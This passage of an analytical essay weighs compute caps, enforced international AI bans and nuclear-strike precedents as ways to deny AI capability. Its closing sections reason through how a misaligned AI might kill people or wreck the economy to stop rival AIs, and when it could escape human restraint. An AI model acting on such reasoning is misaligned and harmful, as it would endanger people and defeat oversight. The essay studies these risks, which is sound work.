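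AI systems that do AI research could also make up for missing chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly calculate that AI could speed up its own progress, without any growth in human labor or training compute, if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9 percent and think it has been rising. If it reaches the threshold, a society could speed up its progress with the chips it already has, so limiting compute is more likely to work before then than after.

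If scarcity cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, it would take between 18 and 19 years, instead of seven, before 16 H100s were enough. That delay is much longer than most attacks on nuclear programs achieved, but it depends on the target having to find the improvements itself. If the rest of the world kept publishing better algorithms, the target could copy them. A state that denies AI to a rival while developing it at home therefore makes its own task harder, unless it can keep its methods secret.

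### Proposals for a ban backed by force

A worldwide ban would avoid this problem by stopping research everywhere. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft treaty for such a ban, which borrows from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. That same year, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that countries in such an agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", which MIRI quotes in its essay on deterrence.

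The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues is much more detailed. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored those above 10²². The ban would rule out models like DeepSeek-R1, which was near the frontier in 2025 and took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Owners would have to keep large clusters of chips in monitored facilities. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms and more efficient chips, because such advances would otherwise force it to lower its limits every year until it was trying to monitor home computers.

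Members would first use diplomacy and sanctions against a country that broke the rules or did not join. As a last resort, any member could use force against projects aimed at superintelligence, and the others would agree not to retaliate. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and would still face the threat of force.

Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the June 2025 strikes on Iran, and the inspections and bombing of Iraq in the 1990s as precedents. They acknowledge that precedents show only that governments can take such measures, not that the measures would work. Stuxnet and the strikes on Iran are poor precedents for a lasting ban. Stuxnet probably gained a year at most, and even Citrinowicz, who considers the June 2025 strikes highly effective, thinks they set Iran back by several years rather than permanently. The inspections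 in Iraq are a better precedent, and closer to what the draft proposes, because force mainly served to back them up.

The draft is weakest against its two leading members, the United States and China. They would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, which could order an inspection only by consensus, so either could block an inspection of itself. Each would also run its own verification and could act without the Council's approval, but acting against the other would mean attacking a nuclear power.

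The ban is meant to last only until the world can build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. It depends on governments coming to believe that superintelligence would endanger them too. If most did, the ban would work mainly by changing what governments want, and force would be used only against the few that disagreed.

### What would restrain a state, a ban or a misaligned AI

A misaligned AI might want to deny people AI for reasons no government has. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues, who start from the book's argument, suggest that an AI might kill people deliberately to stop them from making powerful AIs that could compete with it.

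The table takes four limits on past attackers and gives a judgment of how strongly each would restrain the three deniers.

| Limit | A state | A ban backed by force | A misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | Strong against a nuclear power | Strong if a leading member cheats, weaker otherwise | Strong while people can shut it down |
| Cost | High, and the state pays it alone | Shared, but members also give up some of AI's benefits | Depends on what else it could do with its resources |
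| Poor intelligence | Serious | Less serious with inspectors and whistleblowers | Unknown |
| Public opinion | Grows more important in a long campaign | Affects every member government | None, unless it needs people's cooperation |

A state considering strikes on an AI program would have much more reason to fear retaliation than in most of the nuclear cases, because the leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. Cost and public opinion may also matter more over decades than in a single strike. Israel bombed Osirak in two minutes, but every later government would have to continue a policy of permanent denial. MIRI grants that the threat of sabotage might persuade cautious leaders to abandon a project they expected to lose, although fear of a rival could equally make them take the risk.

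The members of an international ban would have better intelligence than a single state and could share the cost. But they would have to agree to it, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't yet exist. Partial bans would gain little time. They estimate that if only America paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if America and China both paused without global enforcement, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

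A misaligned AI would face fewer of these limits, though perhaps not at first. As long as people controlled its chips and electricity, it would have good reason to fear them. It also couldn't dismantle the chip industry, as a treaty might, because it would need chips itself. If it later ran its own factories and power plants, it would lose most of these reasons for restraint, and it could keep watch for as long as its goals stayed the same. Better analysis might help it find hidden projects, but it would still need some evidence.

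### Whether restrained attackers are a fair guide

States that attacked nuclear programs, or considered it, nearly always showed restraint. Israel bombed one building in Syria and promised not to attack anything else there, and American presidents chose not to strike China or North Korea. Critics can reasonably object that these cases are weak evidence about an attacker that does not fear retaliation or care about the people it would kill.

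Restraint explains only some of the failures. In 1991 the coalition bombed Iraq for about six weeks and tried to destroy its whole nuclear program, but it missed most of the sites because it didn't know about them. Being more willing to kill would not have helped it find those sites, or removed the knowledge of scientists who survived. An AI that wanted only to keep people from building a rival, and otherwise left them alone, would have the same difficulties. It would have to find every project, repeatedly, while the computing power each one needed kept shrinking.

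This reply fails if the attacker doesn't care whether the society survives. Such an attacker doesn't need to know where the hidden sites are, because it can destroy the economy they all depend on. A misaligned AI that found selective denial too unreliable would have a reason to do that. Whether it could succeed would depend on how powerful it was compared with everyone trying to stop it, and no strike on a nuclear program has tested anything similar.
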